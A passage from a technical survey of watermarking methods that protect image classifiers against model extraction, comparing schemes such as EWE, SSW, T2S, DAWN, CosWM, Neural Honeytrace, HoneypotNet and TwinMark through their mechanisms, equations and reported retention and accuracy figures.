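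Mixing features in some layers of a network can be harmless. Frosst and colleagues entangled all the ordinary classes in the hidden layers of unmarked classifiers but left the final layer free to separate them. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 98.8% to 99.2% on MNIST and from 89.7% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues also found slightly better accuracy when they entangled only some layers, and entangling the later ones was enough. Mixing is most likely to do damage when the final layer can no longer separate unaltered source pictures from target ones.

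The main settings affect this balance as follows:

| Scheme | Setting | Effect on the mark | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | Entanglement weight κ | A higher value raises retention | A very high value sharply lowers accuracy |
| EWE | Ordinary batches per trigger batch, r | Above 3, copies lost the mark on Fashion MNIST | Below 1, accuracy fell markedly |
| Margin-based | Size of the margin | A larger margin raises retention | A larger margin lowers accuracy |
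| Margin-based | Trigger weight λ | A higher value raises retention but makes it vary more between runs | A higher value lowers accuracy |
| Margin-based | Number of triggers | More triggers are harder to protect with a full margin | Above 100, accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 |
| MEA-Defender | Evasion loss | Without it, other combinations also set off the mark | Little effect on accuracy |

Changing the pair of classes in EWE sacrifices less accuracy. Jia and colleagues tried all 90 pairs on each of three tasks. The copies' accuracy stayed high, but retention of the mark varied widely. On Fashion MNIST, retention was higher when the average source picture resembled the average target picture, without a loss of accuracy. On Speech Commands, this resemblance did not predict retention, so an owner has to try several pairs. The starting temperature matters little, because training adjusts it.

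The content of the triggers can matter more than any of these numbers. When Kim and colleagues replaced their single photographs with averages of two, the marked CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell to 79.3%. With averages of five, it fell to 44.8%, because the model had to give arbitrary labels to a region containing features of half the classes. Copies of that model still matched 83% of the triggers but were only 44.4% accurate.

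A bad choice shows up in different places, and each calls for a different correction:

- If the marked model itself misses many triggers, as EWE did on CIFAR-10, the owner should change the trigger, the class pair or the proportion of trigger batches before worrying about copies.
- If the marked model knows the triggers but a practice copy does not, the overlap is too weak, and a higher κ or a larger margin may help.
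- If an unmarked model also gives the chosen answers, the triggers resemble the target class too closely. More entanglement will not fix this, and the owner needs a different target or different pictures.
- If ordinary source pictures turn up in the target class, the overlap is too strong. The accuracy for each class shows this more clearly than the overall accuracy.

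## Rehearsing the theft while embedding the mark

An owner who raises κ or widens a margin finds out only after training whether copies keep more of the mark. To find out sooner, the owner can train a simulated copy on the marked model's answers, as a thief would, while the marked model is still being trained. The owner then checks how much of the mark this copy keeps and decides what to change next. Published methods change either the triggers or the marked model itself.

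### Adjusting the triggers

Tan, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Network Watermarking against Model Extraction Attack*, adjust the triggers. Their method, SSW (symmetric shadow model based watermarking), involves three networks:

- The marked model trains on the ordinary data and the triggers.
- A "positive shadow model" trains on ordinary inputs labelled by the marked model, and stands in for a thief's copy.
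- A "negative shadow model" trains on the true labels, and stands in for independent models.

In each round, the owner alters the trigger pictures so that the marked model and the positive shadow give the chosen label while the negative shadow gives a different one. The owner then trains the marked model on the altered triggers and updates the positive shadow from the marked model's new outputs. After the last round, the owner keeps the triggers best suited to an ownership test. The procedure can start from random weights or from trained models.

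The negative shadow is meant to keep the base rate low. Without it, the owner might make an image of a truck labelled "frog" look more like a frog, and independent models would then answer "frog" too. Conferrable examples rely on the same contrast between copies and independent models, but the owner only searches for inputs and does not change the model.

One negative shadow represents many possible independent models, so some risk of false matches remains. When Mei and colleagues ran SSW's published code on CIFAR-10, unmarked models matched 3.0% of the triggers in the version that starts from trained models and 0.6% in the one that starts from random weights. Both rates are low enough for a useful test.

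DeepTracer, the scheme with grids of four pictures, makes more limited use of a practice copy. Yang and colleagues embed the mark first, then extract a practice copy that they use only to pick triggers. They keep a trigger if the marked model and the practice copy both give the chosen answer and an unmarked model doesn't. From these they take the 2,000 on which the practice copy is most confident. On CIFAR-10, the first filter raised retention in extracted copies from 94.6% to 95.9%, and the second raised it to 98.8%. The gain is small because most of the triggers already worked.

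*CodeGenGuard* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the SSW approach to language models that write code. The mark is a harmless stylistic pattern, such as writing `print(x, flush=False)` instead of `print(x)`, and the trigger is a string of tokens placed before the prompt. The owner trains a shadow model to imitate the marked model's output probabilities, and tunes the string until it produces the pattern in both models. To save memory, the two models share one base model and differ only in small sets of added weights. The rehearsal therefore resembles a theft that starts from the owner's base model more than one that starts from random weights.

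### Adjusting the marked model

Mei and colleagues object that SSW changes the marked model only indirectly. It uses the simulated copy's failures to change the triggers, and the new triggers then change the marked model. Their method, T2S ("tuning to survive"), keeps the triggers fixed and uses those failures to change the marked model's weights directly.

T2S also needs no negative shadow during training, because the base rate depends on the triggers and the independent models, and T2S changes neither. The owner still has to pick triggers with a low base rate at the start and measure that rate.

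The owner first trains two models. The simulated copy, with weights θ_S, trains on ordinary data alone. The marked model, with weights θ_T, trains on ordinary data and triggers together, as in any simple scheme. The marked model has now learned the triggers, but copies of it would mostly not inherit them. The owner then repeats a short cycle.

1. The owner sends a batch of ordinary training pictures to the marked model and trains the simulated copy for one step on the answers. The loss L_KD is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, and λ is the step size:

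   θ_S′ = θ_S − λ · ∂L_KD/∂θ_S

2. The owner tests the updated copy on a batch of triggers. The mark's loss L_WM is the cross-entropy between the copy's answers and the chosen labels, so it is high when the copy misses the triggers.

3. The owner works out how a change in the marked model would have changed that loss. The marked model affects it only through the copy, so the chain rule gives

   ∂L_WM/∂θ_T = ∂L_WM/∂θ_S′ · ∂θ_S′/∂θ_T

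4. The owner updates the marked model with this gradient and with the gradient of the utility loss, which is the ordinary classification loss on training pictures:

   θ_T ← θ_T − μ · ( ∂L_WM/∂θ_T + α · ∂L_utility/∂θ_T )

Here μ is the marked model's step size and α, the utility weight, sets how much ordinary accuracy counts against the mark.

The factor ∂θ_S′/∂θ_T in the third step involves second derivatives, because the copy's update already contains a gradient and the owner has to differentiate that gradient again with respect to the marked model's weights. Computing them takes a lot of memory.

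### One update in numbers

Suppose each model is a single number. The copy is at 0, the marked model is at 1, and the owner wants the copy to reach 2, which stands for the mark. Both losses are half the squared difference.

The simulated theft comes first, and it moves the copy towards the marked model. The gradient of ½(copy − marked)² with respect to the copy is 0 − 1 = −1, so a step of 0.1 moves the copy from 0 to 0.1. The mark's loss on the new copy is ½(0.1 − 2)², and its gradient with respect to the copy is −1.9. Raising the marked model by a small amount raises the new copy by a tenth of that amount, because the copy closes a tenth of its distance to the marked model. The gradient for the marked model is therefore −1.9 × 0.1 = −0.19. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the marked model rises above 1, towards the mark.

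If the task requires the marked model to stay at 1, the utility loss pulls it back toward 1. If this loss is also half the squared difference and the cycle is repeated many times, both models settle at 1.5 when α is 0.1 and at about 1.09 when α is 1. The conflict is this direct only because one number has to serve both purposes. A network has many weights, and some combinations of changes may alter its trigger answers while barely affecting ordinary ones.

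In the earlier linear model with two weights, ordinary inputs were multiples of (1, 0), the tilted trigger was (0.6, 0.8), and the copier's step size was 0.5. If the owner raises the marked model's first weight by 0.1, the copy's first weight ends up 0.05 higher after one query, and its trigger output rises by 0.03. Raising the second weight by 0.1 does not change the copy, so the feedback changes only the marked model's first weight, which ordinary answers reveal.

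Training the marked model on the trigger directly does nearly the opposite. Raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the model's trigger output by 0.06, while raising the second by the same amount raises it by 0.08, so most of the mark goes into the weight that copies never learn. With the untilted trigger (0, 1), the feedback from rehearsal is zero for both weights. Rehearsal cannot create overlap where a model has none, and the weight it does change is the one the task depends on.

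### The experiments

Mei and colleagues tested T2S on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, repeating each experiment five times. To make the triggers, they computed a pattern that makes an unmarked model more confident in a source class, added it to 500 pictures of that class and gave them the label of another class. On CIFAR-10 the triggers were trucks labelled "frog", and on CIFAR-100 they were apples labelled "willow tree". An independent model should classify the altered trucks as trucks with even more confidence, and unmarked models gave the assigned label to only 0.1% to 0.3% of the triggers across the three datasets.

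All the marked models gave the chosen answer on every trigger. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.5%, compared with 90.1% without the mark, and the drops in accuracy on the other two datasets were smaller.

The copiers used three kinds of extraction. Two were forms of Knockoff Nets with pictures from the owner's training set as queries (50,000 of them for the two CIFAR tasks), one with soft labels and one with hard labels. The third was Truong and colleagues' method, with 20 million synthetic queries. Mei and colleagues ran four other schemes through the same attacks. Here is the retention for the two Knockoff attacks:

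| Scheme | CIFAR-10, soft | CIFAR-10, hard | CIFAR-100, soft | CIFAR-100, hard | Tiny-ImageNet, soft | Tiny-ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped text | 1.2% | 0% | 34.7% | 0% | 1.1% | 0% |
| EWE | 15.0% | 0.6% | 50.8% | 3.6% | 43.8% | 10.4% |
| SSW, from trained models | 65.3% | 21.6% | 91.2% | 15.4% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| SSW, from random weights | 89.6% | 72.4% | 92.7% | 34.8% | 89.3% | 88.0% |
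| T2S | 99.9% | 97.6% | 95.4% | 68.7% | 93.9% | 90.4% |

The three schemes that rehearse the theft do far better than the two that don't. T2S's advantage over SSW is clearest with hard labels on the two CIFAR datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, its lead over the better version of SSW is smaller than the variation between runs. *Review of watermarking for deep neural networks* (Tan, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives SSW its top rating for resistance to extraction and EWE a middle one. The soft-label results support SSW's rating, but its 34.8% with hard labels on CIFAR-100 is much weaker.

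Most of these copies were accurate enough to be useful. With soft labels, the T2S copies were 86.9% accurate on CIFAR-10, 65.3% on CIFAR-100 and 48.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, each within five percentage points of the marked model. With hard labels, they were less accurate, at 82.0%, 59.5% and 36.4%.

With synthetic queries, T2S copies kept at least 99% of the mark on every dataset. This is weak evidence for T2S, because copies kept 65% to 85% of even the stamped-text mark under the same attack. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet copies were also poor, at 30.8% and 12.2% accuracy.

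Correct hard labels contain no information about the mark, so retention of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 implies that the marked model mislabels some of the queried pictures in a way that trains the copy to answer "frog" on the triggers. The average accuracy loss of about half a point could come from a five-point loss in just one of the ten classes, so an owner needs the class-by-class check here too.

Retention with hard labels was much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, so fewer answers can carry the mark. But this can't be the whole reason, because Tiny-ImageNet has more classes and retention there was still 90.4%.

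### Other copiers and other triggers

Mei and colleagues also used soft labels to copy the CIFAR-10 model, a convolutional ResNet-18, into three other architectures. The copy in another convolutional network kept almost 100% of the mark. The other two copies were transformer-based networks, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. They kept 80.5% and 85.2% of the mark, with accuracies of 70.8% and 83.0%. For Tiny-ImageNet, the marked model was partly a transformer, and retention across four architectures ranged from 86.1% to 96.6%. Mei and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture don't directly affect T2S, and attribute the transformers' weaker results to their need for larger datasets. The drop on CIFAR-10 is large enough that an owner should allow for it.

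The mark also survived when the queries came from a different dataset than the model's training data. Copies of the CIFAR-10 model kept at least 99.8% of the mark whether the queries came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 or Tiny-ImageNet. Copies of the CIFAR-100 model kept between 94.5% (with CIFAR-10 queries) and 98.5% (with Tiny-ImageNet queries). Mei and colleagues suggest that training on the task partly works against the mark on the owner's own kind of picture, but not on pictures the model has never seen. Zhu and colleagues' hard pictures also survived better when the queries came from another dataset.

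To separate the effect of rehearsal from that of the triggers, Mei and colleagues embedded three types of trigger with and without it, and copied the models with soft labels:

| Trigger type | CIFAR-10, without rehearsal | CIFAR-10, with rehearsal | CIFAR-100, without rehearsal | CIFAR-100, with rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from outside the task | 52.3% | 94.5% | 52.7% | 94.6% |
| Blend of two classes | 31.3% | 99.7% | 21.5% | 94.7% |
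| Source class with added pattern | 3.7% | 99.9% | 28.9% | 97.4% |

This is the strongest evidence for the method. On CIFAR-10, the triggers with the lowest retention without rehearsal had the highest retention with it, so a lucky choice of pictures can't explain the gain. The last figure, 97.4%, is slightly above the 95.4% that the same kind of trigger reached in the main experiment. The blends are the type MEA-Defender uses, though without its special losses. Mei and colleagues left MEA-Defender itself out of the comparison because its released code gave them lower retention than most of the published figures.

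The added-pattern triggers also reduced accuracy the least. Lowering the utility weight α raises retention but makes the marked model less accurate, yet with these triggers retention and accuracy both stayed high at every value tried. The default α was 50 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100. Rehearsal lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 copies from 86.7% to 83.3% with blends, but made almost no difference with added patterns.

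The choice of classes matters less than it does in EWE. Over all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, copies kept 99.3% of the mark on average, and 78% with the worst pair, cats labelled "dog". But the marked models were 88.3% accurate on average, so marking with a typical pair lowers accuracy by nearly two percentage points, more than with the truck and frog pair used in the main experiment.

### Why the models need training first

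The rehearsal is short. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, retention of the mark in real extracted copies rose sharply after one epoch of rehearsal. The marked model's accuracy dipped at first and recovered over the following epochs.

The rehearsal fails if both models start from random weights. Mei and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, and after 30 epochs the model was stuck at 36.5% accuracy and 23.0% on the triggers. One likely reason is that an untrained marked model's outputs are useless for training the simulated copy, so the copy's errors on the triggers don't show whether the mark transfers. Starting both from trained, unmarked models works, though the marked model learns slightly fewer triggers. An owner who already has a marked model can start from it and add only the rehearsal.

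With SSW, by contrast, the version that starts from random weights did better in nearly every test. For soft labels on CIFAR-10, it scored 89.6%, against 65.3% for the other version. SSW's feedback goes to the images without having to pass through the training step of a partly trained copy.

### Where a rehearsal can mislead

In T2S, the feedback comes from simulating one kind of thief, whose copy has the marked model's architecture and learns from soft labels on the owner's training pictures. Mei and colleagues call this the worst case because such a thief knows the most. This thief will make the best copy, but another thief's copy may keep less of the mark. The lower figures for transformers and for hard labels on CIFAR-100 both come from thieves who differ from the simulated one.

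The simulated copy also starts as a fully trained classifier, and each calculation follows the marked model's influence through only one training step. The owner never simulates the full training of a thief's copy that starts from random weights. The high retention in the main experiments suggests that feedback from the simulation still works well for such copies, at least when thieves train them only on the marked model's answers.

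It carries over less well to someone who also has true labels. Mei and colleagues distilled their marked models into MobileNet-v2, a smaller network, using the marked model's soft labels together with the correct labels of the training data:

| Scheme | CIFAR-10: student's accuracy | CIFAR-10: retention | CIFAR-100: student's accuracy | CIFAR-100: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSW, from trained models | 89.4% | 60.4% ± 16.3 | 67.4% | 56.6% ± 21.8 |
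| SSW, from random weights | 89.4% | 60.0% ± 31.8 | 68.0% | 45.4% ± 18.3 |
| T2S | 90.2% | 73.9% ± 18.9 | 68.1% | 80.7% ± 4.0 |

T2S retention on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to an average of 73.9%, and the students were as accurate as an unmarked model. Mei and colleagues attribute the drop to the true labels, which is plausible because Kim and colleagues saw a similar drop for margin-based marks. But the students also had a different architecture, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. The average is still far above the base rate. The 19-point spread between runs is more worrying, as it was with EWE.

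A thief can also learn most of the task without the marked model. In *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026) start their copies from a network trained on unlabelled pictures. They tested four marks, not including SSW or T2S, and the copies kept little of most of them.

An owner can broaden the rehearsal by simulating a thief who uses a different architecture or different data. For DeepTracer's filter on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues queried the marked model with Tiny-ImageNet images and trained the practice copy on its outputs. The copy was an AlexNet, an older architecture than the marked model's. T2S could in principle alternate between several simulated copies, some with other architectures and some also trained on true labels, but each would add to the computation needed for training.

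## Marking the answers instead of the model

The schemes described so far train a mark into the owner's model and rely on ordinary answers to carry it to a copy. An owner who keeps the model on a server can instead alter the answers that the copier trains on. The triggers can then come from the copier's own queries, which removes the main reason fresh networks lose a mark. But the owner can't tell a copier from an honest customer, so honest customers get altered answers too. A thief who takes the weights may also avoid the mark, because some of these schemes leave the model unmarked.

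### DAWN: a few deliberately wrong answers

DAWN, by Szyller and colleagues, is a program that sits between the customers and the model and replaces a few of the model's answers, usually well under 0.5%, with wrong ones. If a customer trains a network on the answers, the queries whose answers were replaced become its trigger set.

A keyed hash makes the selection. It combines the input with a secret key and produces 256 bits that look random to anyone without the key but are always the same for the same input. DAWN reads the first 128 bits as a number h and applies the rule

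return a wrong answer if h < r · 2¹²⁸

where r is the share of queries to mark. Suppose r is 0.5%. If h is 0.0031 of the way from 0 to 2¹²⁸, the picture gets a wrong answer, and if h is 0.62 of the way, it gets the model's real answer.

The other 128 bits determine the wrong answer. They are the key for shuffling the highest class probabilities, so 70% cat, 25% fox and 5% dog might become 5% cat, 25% fox and 70% dog. The result looks like a normal answer. The shuffling also works if the service returns only hard labels, in which case the customer receives "dog".

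A copy memorises these mistakes as a marked model memorises Adi and colleagues' abstract images, but here the copier does the training, without knowing about the mark. Independent models rarely give the same answers, because they usually give the correct class. They can match when the owner's model was wrong and the shuffle happened to put the correct class on top.

The mark also identifies the customer. Different customers send different pictures, so the hash selects a different trigger set for each customer, and the owner keeps a record of every set. If several accounts pool their answers, the copy learns a smaller part of its mark from each one, so the owner has to raise r in proportion to the number of accounts. For a classifier of 256 object categories, Szyller and colleagues estimate that the owner could cover 35 pooled accounts and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

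### Near-identical queries

Because the hash depends only on the picture, a copier learns nothing by sending the same picture again, even from another account. But changing a single pixel changes the hash completely, so the copier could send several slightly altered versions of each picture and discard any picture whose answers disagree.

Szyller and colleagues therefore propose hashing a coarse description of the picture. They take the activity of a middle layer of the owner's model and replace each value with 1 if it is above that feature's median on the training data, and with 0 otherwise. Small changes to the picture usually leave this string of ones and zeros unchanged. In a test, they sent ten altered versions of each of 10,000 MNIST digits. Among the pictures that DAWN had marked, at least 85% of the versions with small changes kept both the same description and the same predicted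 class, as did 74% of those with the largest changes.

The DAWN extraction experiments used the plain hash, so they don't show how well the coarse version works in a full attack. Later measurements suggest that the choice of hash matters. In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested DAWN against a smoothing attack, which queries several altered versions of each picture and trains on the average answer. Retention fell from 49% to 6% on CIFAR-10 and from 45% to 0.2% on a set of 200 bird species. The starting figures are close to the maximum because Xu and colleagues assumed that only half of all queries came from the copier. They describe their version of DAWN as flipping labels at random, so the result probably reflects DAWN without the coarse hash.

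### What copies kept and what customers lost

Szyller and colleagues ran two extraction attacks. The first, against the three small networks, relied mainly on synthetic queries and received only hard labels. The second, against the three large networks, used Knockoff Nets and received full probabilities.

| Owner's model | Wrong answers returned | Copy's accuracy without DAWN | Copy's accuracy with DAWN | Retention |
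|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | 0.426% | 95.0% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small network | 0.184% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.068% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 0.047% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 0.109% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| 256 object categories, large network | 0.027% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

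Retention was high throughout, including in the copies that were good enough to be useful. These changes are also much smaller than those that EWE or margin-based marks make to a model.

The rates differ because Szyller and colleagues calculated each by dividing the number of triggers needed for convincing proof by the number of queries needed for a usable copy. With 256 classes, a chance match is rare, so 27 triggers are enough, and 27 out of 100,000 queries is 0.027%. The rate is therefore only as reliable as the owner's estimate of how many queries a copier needs. A copier who managed with 10,000 would receive only about three triggers.

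The digit service gives a deliberately wrong answer to about one query in 235, and the object service to about one in 3,700, so the average customer notices little. But a customer who sends an affected picture gets the same wrong answer every time, so asking again doesn't help. For a service that reads medical scans, this could matter more than the small drop in average accuracy.

A copier can also try to stop the new network from memorising odd labels. Szyller and colleagues tested this with a copier who had correct labels for the whole training set except 250 triggers. A large CIFAR-10 network still learned 98% of the triggers. A small network trained in the ordinary way learned 73% of them and reached 76% accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the triggers learned to 25% and accuracy only to 75%. This removed most of the mark, although 25% is still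 well above the 10% expected by chance. Szyller and colleagues add that a copier needs spare labelled pictures to find good settings, and seldom has them.

### CosWM: a wave in the probabilities

Some copiers train on the average answer of several services. If one of four services returns DAWN's 70% dog and the other three return 70% cat, the average is about 54% cat and 21% dog, so averaging removes the trigger. *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) presents CosWM, which was designed for this case. CosWM makes a small change to every answer instead of a large change to a few.

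The owner chooses a class, a frequency f and a random direction v in the space of pictures, and keeps all three secret. The product v·x gives the position of picture x along that direction. The service then changes the chosen class's probability q to

q′ = (q + ε(1 + cos(f · v·x))) / (1 + 2ε)

and shifts the other classes the opposite way, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. With ε = 0.05, a probability of 80% becomes anything from 72.7% to 81.8%, depending on the picture's position. Plotted against that position, the answers form a wave. The owner also trains the model with this wave in its output, which kept the loss of accuracy within one percentage point.

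Averaging the answers with those of other models shrinks the wave but doesn't change its frequency. Averaging over eight models reduces the swing from about 4.5 percentage points either way to about 0.6. To look for the wave in a suspect model, the owner queries it with pictures that the copier had sent, sorts the answers by v·x and measures how much of their variation has frequency f. To detect the wave, Charette and colleagues needed about 100 usable answers from a copy of one model and about 1,000 from a copy of an eight-model average.

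The CIFAR-10 tests ranked 10 copies and 100 other models by the strength of the mark. When the copier used one or two models, CosWM and DAWN separated the copies from the other models about equally well, and conferrable examples did worse than both. When the copier used four or eight models, of which only one carried a mark, CosWM did clearly better than DAWN.

The method depends on both the original model and the copy returning probabilities. A copier who receives only hard labels sees the wave only where it changes the top class, which is rare by design. If the copy returns only hard labels, the owner can't read the wave from its answers, even if the copy has learned it.

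### Neural Honeytrace: answers that lean towards a trigger

Xu and colleagues observe that a model marked with MEA-Defender, whose triggers combine two classes, gives the owner's target class a slightly higher probability for ordinary pictures that resemble the triggers. They conclude that a copy can learn the mark from this gradual increase without seeing a trigger. Neural Honeytrace produces the increase by calculation, so the owner can add it to a finished model without retraining, and change or remove it later.

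The service compares each query with a stored set of triggers, using the features in the model's last hidden layer, and calculates a similarity s between 0 and 1. It then mixes the model's scores for the query with typical scores for the target class:

mixed scores = (1 − s^α) · original scores + s^α · target scores

With α = 2, a query with s = 0.5 gets a quarter of its scores from the target class, and one with s = 0.1 gets 1%. If the model is at least 95% confident, the service first replaces s with s² so that the model's most confident answers change less.

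Hard labels hide most of this mixing, so the service also replaces some answers with the target label, with probability s^β. With β = 3, it does this for one in eight queries at s = 0.5 and one in a thousand at s = 0.1. A single hard label doesn't reveal how similar a picture is to the triggers, but over thousands of queries the copy can learn that the target class becomes more common as similarity increases. As in DAWN, the service gives some wrong answers as a result.

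Xu and colleagues extracted copies using Knockoff Nets and images from outside the task. The CIFAR-10 copies kept 65.0% of the mark with soft labels and 47.8% with hard labels, and both were over 81% accurate. Under the smoothing attack, copies kept 68.8%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the lowest retention was 36.6%, compared with 11.6% for MEA-Defender and 2.1% for EWE.

Two results weaken the case. First, the most accurate copies had the lowest retention. When the copier used the owner's CIFAR-10 training pictures with soft labels, the copy was 89.4% accurate, but retention fell to 29.2%. Second, on the bird species, the soft-label copy was only 42.6% accurate, while copies of models with the other marks reached 73% to 74%. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the stolen copy less useful, but it also means that the service gave heavily distorted answers to pictures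 from outside its task. An honest customer with unusual pictures would presumably get distorted answers too, and accuracy on ordinary test pictures wouldn't reveal the problem.

### HoneypotNet: a new output layer

In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) change only the last layer of the owner's model, which turns features into class scores. They assume that the owner may not have access to the original training data. The trigger is a small square patch that the owner can paste onto any picture to make a copy give the target class. The patch is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model on many inputs.

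The owner rehearses the theft, as in SSW and T2S, by repeating three steps:

1. The owner trains a small simulated copy on the answers that the new output layer gives to 5,000 general photographs.
2. The owner adjusts the patch so that the simulated copy more often gives the target class.
3. The owner trains the output layer to agree with the original model on ordinary pictures and to give the target class on pictures with the patch.

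The output layer can only reweight features that the model already computes. If it responds to features that the patch activates, it also slightly changes the model's answers for ordinary pictures with similar features, and those answers can carry the mark.

Wang and colleagues tested five extraction attacks, each with 30,000 ImageNet queries. The results below are for Knockoff Nets with soft labels and for an attack designed for hard labels, with the accuracy of copies of the unprotected model in brackets.

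| Task | Soft labels: retention | Soft labels: copy's accuracy | Hard labels: retention | Hard labels: copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 82.3% (83.0%) | 76.3% | 75.0% (76.6%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 50.6% (52.7%) | 79.9% | 38.8% (40.0%) |
| 200 bird species | 78.4% | 60.0% (61.3%) | 92.6% | 30.5% (33.0%) |
| 256 object categories | 79.0% | 69.0% (73.3%) | 78.9% | 48.0% (50.5%) |

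Copies of the unprotected models gave the target class at most 2% of the time, so the mark is distinctive. It also worked in copies with other architectures, though they put anywhere from 52% to 97% of patched pictures into the target class.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an owner who finds a copy could also use the patch to make it fail on any picture, which would deter thieves. But the copy's users, who may not know that the model is stolen, would then get wrong answers. The owner's model is also at some risk, because it began to respond strongly to the patch itself when CIFAR-10 patches were larger than 6 × 6 pixels.

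### When the service returns only hard labels

The CIFAR-10 results show how much each method depends on what the copier sends:

| Scheme | Copier's queries | Retention with hard labels | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | Mostly synthetic pictures | 71.2% | 61.0% |
| HoneypotNet | ImageNet | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| Neural Honeytrace | Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 81.6% |
| Neural Honeytrace | Owner's training pictures | 22.2% | 89.1% |

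Correct hard labels can't carry a watermark, but an ImageNet picture of a piano has no correct CIFAR-10 class, so the service can give it whichever label helps the watermark without making an error that the owner's accuracy test would catch. HoneypotNet's high figures come entirely from such queries. A copier with many pictures from the task itself gives the service much less opportunity to choose labels this way, as the last row suggests.

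DAWN doesn't need that room, because it gives wrong answers to task pictures as readily as to any others. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it kept 49% with hard labels, about the most that their set-up allowed. In the same tests, copies trained with hard labels kept 41% of MEA-Defender's mark on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the bird species, but only 14% on CIFAR-100. These results qualify Lv and colleagues' report that the mark does not survive hard labels.

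### TwinMark: one message in two outputs

Some services return a picture's features, a list of numbers called an embedding, as well as or instead of class scores. Customers use embeddings to search for similar pictures, and a copier can train a network to reproduce them. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) presents TwinMark, which hides the same secret message, usually 64 bits long, in both the scores and the features. The owner derives the message from a secret key and reads it back without trigger inputs.

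To mark the scores, the service adds a small pattern that depends on the predicted class c:

z′(x) = z(x) + α · G · C · (b × ψ_c)

Here z(x) is the list of ordinary scores, or logits, and α sets the strength of the mark. The message b is a list of 64 signs, each +1 or −1, and ψ_c is a second list of signs for class c. The service multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The matrix C then compresses the 64 results into 32 numbers, and G spreads these over the class scores so that the additions sum to zero. This matters because converting scores to probabilities erases any amount added equally to all of them.

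To read the message, the owner averages the suspect's scores over many pictures of each class, so the mark is said to lie in the class-mean logits. Suppose the bit is +1, and the class signs are +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The service pushes the cat average up along the bit's direction and the dog average down. If the copy's averages along that direction are 0.15 and −0.05, multiplying each by its class sign gives 0.15 and 0.05. Their mean is positive, so the owner reads +1. The different signs also make longer messages possible. A single class yields only 32 numbers, too few to determine 64 bits, but 100 classes yield 3,200.

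The feature mark lies in the second moment, a table of the average product of every pair of features:

Σ = (1/L) · Σₓ u(x)u(x)ᵀ

where u(x) is the feature list of picture x, scaled to length 1, and L is the number of pictures. For each bit, the key defines a weighted sum of the entries in this table, and the sign of the sum is the bit. The owner trains the model so that these signs spell out the message on a fixed set of ordinary pictures.

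### Why a copy inherits only the mark in the output it imitates

Someone who copies the features trains the new network to match u(x). If the match is good, the averages also match, so the copy carries the feature mark. That training doesn't use the owner's class scores, and the copy's output layer learns from true labels, which don't contain the pattern. Someone who copies the probabilities trains the new network to reproduce the scores, but its internal features can differ from the owner's.

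Karim and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with ten marked models, each with its own key and random seed. They trained two copies of each model, one on features and the other on probabilities, and also used the true labels for both. Guessing each bit at random would give an error rate of 50%.

| Mark in the owner's model | Copy imitates | Wrong bits in feature mark | Wrong bits in score mark | Copies detected |
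|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | Features | 2.7% | 48.9% | 10 of 10 |
| Features only | Probabilities | 48.1% | 50.0% | 0 of 10 |
| Scores only | Features | 50.0% | 49.7% | 0 of 10 |
| Scores only | Probabilities | 48.9% | 11.4% | 10 of 10 |
| Both | Features | 3.4% | 49.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Both | Probabilities | 49.8% | 11.1% | 10 of 10 |

The pattern is as clear as expected from the argument, but part of it is due to the set-up. The owner reads the feature mark through an extra layer, and training on probabilities leaves that layer in its random starting state.

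The copies also began with the same random weights as the marked models, which might have helped the marks transfer to them. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Karim and colleagues also trained copies with four other architectures, which shared no starting weights with the marked model. They detected all 20 of these copies trained on features and 19 of the 20 trained on probabilities.

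Both marks together lowered the model's accuracy from 62.6% to 61.4%. The copies' accuracy hardly changed, but similarity search with the feature-trained copies became 4.4 percentage points less accurate. The owner also has to include the score mark in training. When Karim and colleagues added it to a finished model, they detected only two of the ten copies from its scores.

They also ran CosWM on the same data. Its own test detected the wave in nine of the ten marked models but in none of the copies. Charette and colleagues had ranked copies against other models on CIFAR-10, whereas this test required the signal to pass a fixed threshold on CIFAR-100, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The results suggest that CosWM's success depends heavily on the setting.

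### Certified bits and stated limits

For some bits, Karim and colleagues can prove that the bit's score has the right sign in the copy. They measure how far the score is from zero in the marked model and calculate a limit on how much it can have changed in the copy. If the limit is smaller than the distance, the score cannot have changed sign.

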